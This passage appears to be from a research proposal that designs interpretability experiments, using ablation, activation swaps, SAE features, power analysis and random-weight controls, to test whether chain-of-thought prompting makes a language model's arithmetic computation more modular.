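3. **Select components on the first half.** For each subtask and condition, patch between problems that have the same wording but different numbers, and rank attention heads and small groups of MLP neurons by their effect. Keep the same number of components in every condition.
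4. **Plot recovery on the second half.** Restore the components one by one, starting with the highest ranked, and plot the recovery ratio against their number. The area under the curve measures localisation.
5. **Ablate each set and measure every subtask.** Replace the set's outputs, only in the pass that writes the answer, with their averages over other problems in the same condition.
6. **Repeat with random sets.** Match each set's size, its distribution over layers and the typical size of its activations.
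7. **Search again after each ablation.** Rank the components in the damaged model on the first half, add any that have become important, and ablate the enlarged set on the second half.
8. **Swap parts between problems.** Copy the operation or an intermediate result from one problem into another, and count how often the model gives the answer that the combination implies.
9. **Repeat with SAE features.** Train one SAE on equal numbers of activations from both prompts, and measure the effect of its reconstruction error with no features changed.

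The experimenter ablates a single forward pass in every condition, so the ablation doesn't damage a long CoT reply more than a short answer. A second version of the experiment could also ablate the components while the model reads the question, since some of the computation may happen then.

Heads that fetch numbers from the text will probably appear in all three sets, which would keep the index below 1 even if the calculations were completely separate. Removing the shared heads from every set and repeating step 5 would show how much they lower the index.

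Random sets need careful matching because some heads are sensitive to any disturbance. When Dura and colleagues selected heads by their response to random activations instead of real ones, removing those heads still cut CoT accuracy to 12.5% or 28.1%, depending on the measure. Removing randomly chosen heads left it at 37.5%. A control set of heads chosen for their sensitivity to random activations would therefore be useful. Csordás and colleagues likewise advise against drawing conclusions about how much two functions share unless the score differs enough from a reference score.

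Cheng and colleagues have already tried the kind of swap needed in step 8, with direct answers. They copied the internal state at one layer from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. At layers 13 and 14, this made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7. From layer 15 onwards, the copied state also carried the numbers, and the model shifted towards 8, the first problem's answer. So the operation can be replaced while the original numbers stay in use, which is good evidence that the two are separable within a single pass. The proposed experiment would make the same swap with CoT prompting and count how often the model answers 18, 8, the original 4 or something else.

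For intermediate results, the researcher would use the full apple problem and replace the internal state for 3 with that for 5, leaving the text unchanged. The researcher should score only the next token, because a model that keeps writing may solve the problem afresh, and its answer would then reveal little about the swapped part. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that states copied from words such as verbs often led a model to write out a correct solution, while states from mathematical tokens tended to produce a quick answer that was rarely right. The researcher should also run the dormant-path check on successful swaps.

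### When no single component specialises

The procedure could find no specialisation among heads, neurons or features although separate parts exist, because the parts may be directions that cut across all of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions. They trained a rotation of a network's activations so that one block of the new coordinates was enough for one task and another block for a second task, then set each block to zero and measured both tasks on new data. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

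$$\text{DDI} = \max\{0,\ \min(a_1, a_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\}$$

Here $a_i$ is the loss of accuracy on task $i$ when its own block is missing, and $c_i$ is the collateral loss. The index is positive only if the smaller $a_i$ exceeds the larger $c_i$.

In one recurrent network trained on 11 tasks, the index for a pair of unrelated tasks was 0.00 when the researchers removed individual units, 0.37 after a rotation, and 0.47 after a more flexible linear transformation. A researcher who tested only individual units would have concluded that the network wasn't modular. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in small language models, but they judged the separation by whether similar sentences lay close together and didn't use ablation.

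A search for rotations is worth adding as a tenth step if the first nine find nothing. It has far more freedom than a ranking of heads and could find a favourable split by chance, so it needs the same held-out problems and at least as much data in each condition.

### An invented result

Suppose the experiment gave the results below, which are made up. Each entry is the percentage of test problems that the model gets wrong with a set of components ablated. The model solved all of the problems before ablation, so each entry is also the drop in accuracy.

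| Condition | Components removed | Addition | Subtraction | Copying | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Addition set | 42 | 30 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Direct | Subtraction set | 26 | 38 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Direct | Copying set | 16 | 14 | 35 | 0.40 |
| CoT | Addition set | 44 | 16 | 6 | 0.60 |
| CoT | Subtraction set | 18 | 42 | 6 | 0.56 |
| CoT | Copying set | 8 | 12 | 36 | 0.57 |

In the first row, the average drop on the other two subtasks is 21 points, so the index is (42 − 21)/(42 + 21) = 0.33. The average index is 0.36 with direct prompting and 0.57 with CoT, a difference of 0.21. The drop on each set's own subtask is about the same under both prompts, but the drops on the other subtasks are smaller with CoT, especially between addition and subtraction.

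For those two operations, the double dissociation index rises from 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08 to 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24. The index is a useful second measure because it depends on the size of the drops as well as their ratio. When comparing prompts, it is better to leave out the step that turns negative values into 0, because that step would hide differences between two poor results.

A bootstrap shows how much the difference of 0.21 depends on which problems were in the test. With 400 test templates, the researcher draws 400 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates both tables and the difference. The researcher repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Each draw should keep a template's three problems together, along with their results under both prompts. For the invented numbers, a normal approximation that treats every outcome as independent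 gives an interval of about 0.14 to 0.28.

This interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of components or the choice of model. The researcher could check the choice of components by swapping the two halves, repeating the search and seeing whether the difference stays about the same. Two models are too few to estimate how much the choice of model matters.

### How many problems?

With drops like those in the example, and under the same assumption of independence, the standard error of the difference is about $0.67/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of test problems for each subtask. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, the experiment needs

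$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.67}{\delta}\right)^2$$

That gives about 90 test problems per subtask for a difference of 0.2, 350 for 0.1 and 1,400 for 0.05. With 32 problems per subtask, the interval in the example would run from about −0.02 to 0.44. Because that interval includes zero, the result would not show whether the prompts differ.

A difference of 0.1 seems a reasonable target. Detecting it would take 350 templates for testing and, if the halves are equal, another 350 for selecting components. If the model solved all three versions under both prompts for 60% of templates, the researcher would have to start with about 1,170 templates, or 3,500 problems. Cheng and colleagues generated almost exactly that many, so the number is realistic. The researcher should replace these guesses with measurements from a pilot run, because smaller drops would make the index noisier.

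The experiment also requires a manageable amount of computation, at least for small models. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to patch every head at one token position in their 0.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 1,050 selection problems would take about nine hours per condition on one graphics card. An 8-billion-parameter model would take much longer, and patching groups of neurons would add more time.

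### Can the method recognise a modular network?

If the experiment found no difference, the reason could be that the method can't detect modularity. Researchers should first try it on networks whose structure they know.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark. Two neurons detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. As drawn, the whole circuit has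 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Replacing everything outside these circuits with average values preserved performance on the tasks, and deleting the circuits badly damaged it. The proposed method should therefore give a much steeper recovery curve in the sparse model than in the ordinary one. The specialisation index is harder to predict because, as Gao and colleagues note, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in ordinary models. They have released the sparse models and circuits, so other groups can run this check without training anything. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses another sparse model with an ordinary counterpart, which would allow a second comparison.

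Networks with partial separation are useful too, because the index should measure degrees of separation as well as recognise extreme cases. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes parts of networks that kept high accuracy on their own rules but lost some accuracy on others, by an amount that depended on how much the calculations overlapped.

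None of these checks covers the central comparison, which is between two prompts given to a network with fixed weights. To test the method on that comparison, a researcher could build a small network in which one input signal sends addition and subtraction through separate neurons and another sends them through the same neurons. The computation would be more modular after the first signal, even though the weights never change. If the method didn't detect this difference, its results for CoT prompting would mean very little.

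### What should the method find in an untrained network?

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that apparently responded to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from neural network research, in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends routinely running the full analysis on such networks as a test.

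A copy of Llama-3 8B with random weights would solve none of the problems, so its accuracy couldn't fall and the accuracy-based index would be undefined. The researcher can still measure changes in logits, select components and draw recovery curves. If the random copy's curve is also steeper for the CoT prompt, the cause must be something like the length or layout of the text, and only a larger difference in the trained model counts as evidence. Training a new output layer on top of the random network would be a poor fix, because Béna and Goodman found that retraining everything between the hidden state and the output gave excellent performance on their simple task even when the other weights were random.

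Comparing against random weights is an easy test to pass, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only some blocks, rotating the activations at random and using versions of the model from partway through training. Another useful check for this experiment is to keep the trained model and shuffle the labels, so that the problems labelled "addition" are a mixture of all three subtasks. The selected sets should then do similar damage to all three subtasks, and the index should be close to 0. A clearly positive value would point to a mistake in the selection or the split.

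### What each hypothesis predicts

The experiment would give a different combination of results under each of the four hypotheses in the table. "Hybrid answers" correctly combine parts of two problems after a swap, such as 18 in the example above.

| Hypothesis | Index with CoT, compared with direct | Addition in a written step, compared with the bare sum | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| More modular | Higher, for both accuracy and logits | At least as specialised | More hybrid answers with CoT |
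| Only sparser | About the same, although fewer units are active | About the same | No more hybrid answers with CoT |
| Only easier steps | Higher for accuracy, but not for logits | About the same | Similar once confidence is matched |
| Division over time | No higher | About the same | Changing a written 3 to 5 gives 11 |

A steeper recovery curve by itself shouldn't count as greater modularity, because the curve may steepen even if the computation only becomes sparser, since fewer active components can then account for the effect. Sparsity alone would also reduce the overlap between the sets, but only by as much as chance predicts for smaller sets.

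The hypothesis that CoT prompting helps by making each step easier already has some support. Cheng and colleagues tested models separately on finding the right expression for a problem and on calculating its value. Averaged over four models, CoT prompting improved calculation by 58.7 points, but it improved the choice of expression by only 17.6 points when problems used numbers and 6.7 when they used letters instead. So written steps help mostly by making the arithmetic easier. This could happen without any change in which components do the arithmetic.

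But suppose an addition in a written step is as specialised as a bare sum, and both are more specialised than an addition inside a direct answer, even when measured in logits. That would count as more modular computation, because CoT prompting would be leading the model to use a separable mechanism that it already has but doesn't fully use when answering directly. The supplied-steps condition would show whether the model has to write the steps itself, and the condition with CoT examples and an immediate answer would show whether the examples have this effect before the first step.

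Division over time can be true alongside any of the others, since it concerns how results pass from one step to the next. Problems with two additions would test it more sharply. If the model reuses one mechanism, removing the same set of components should impair the first and second written additions equally, whereas a direct answer would need separate components for each. The index would then be lower with CoT when the subtasks are defined as the two additions, even if it is higher when they are defined as addition and subtraction. The researcher should therefore report both versions and choose the main one in advance.
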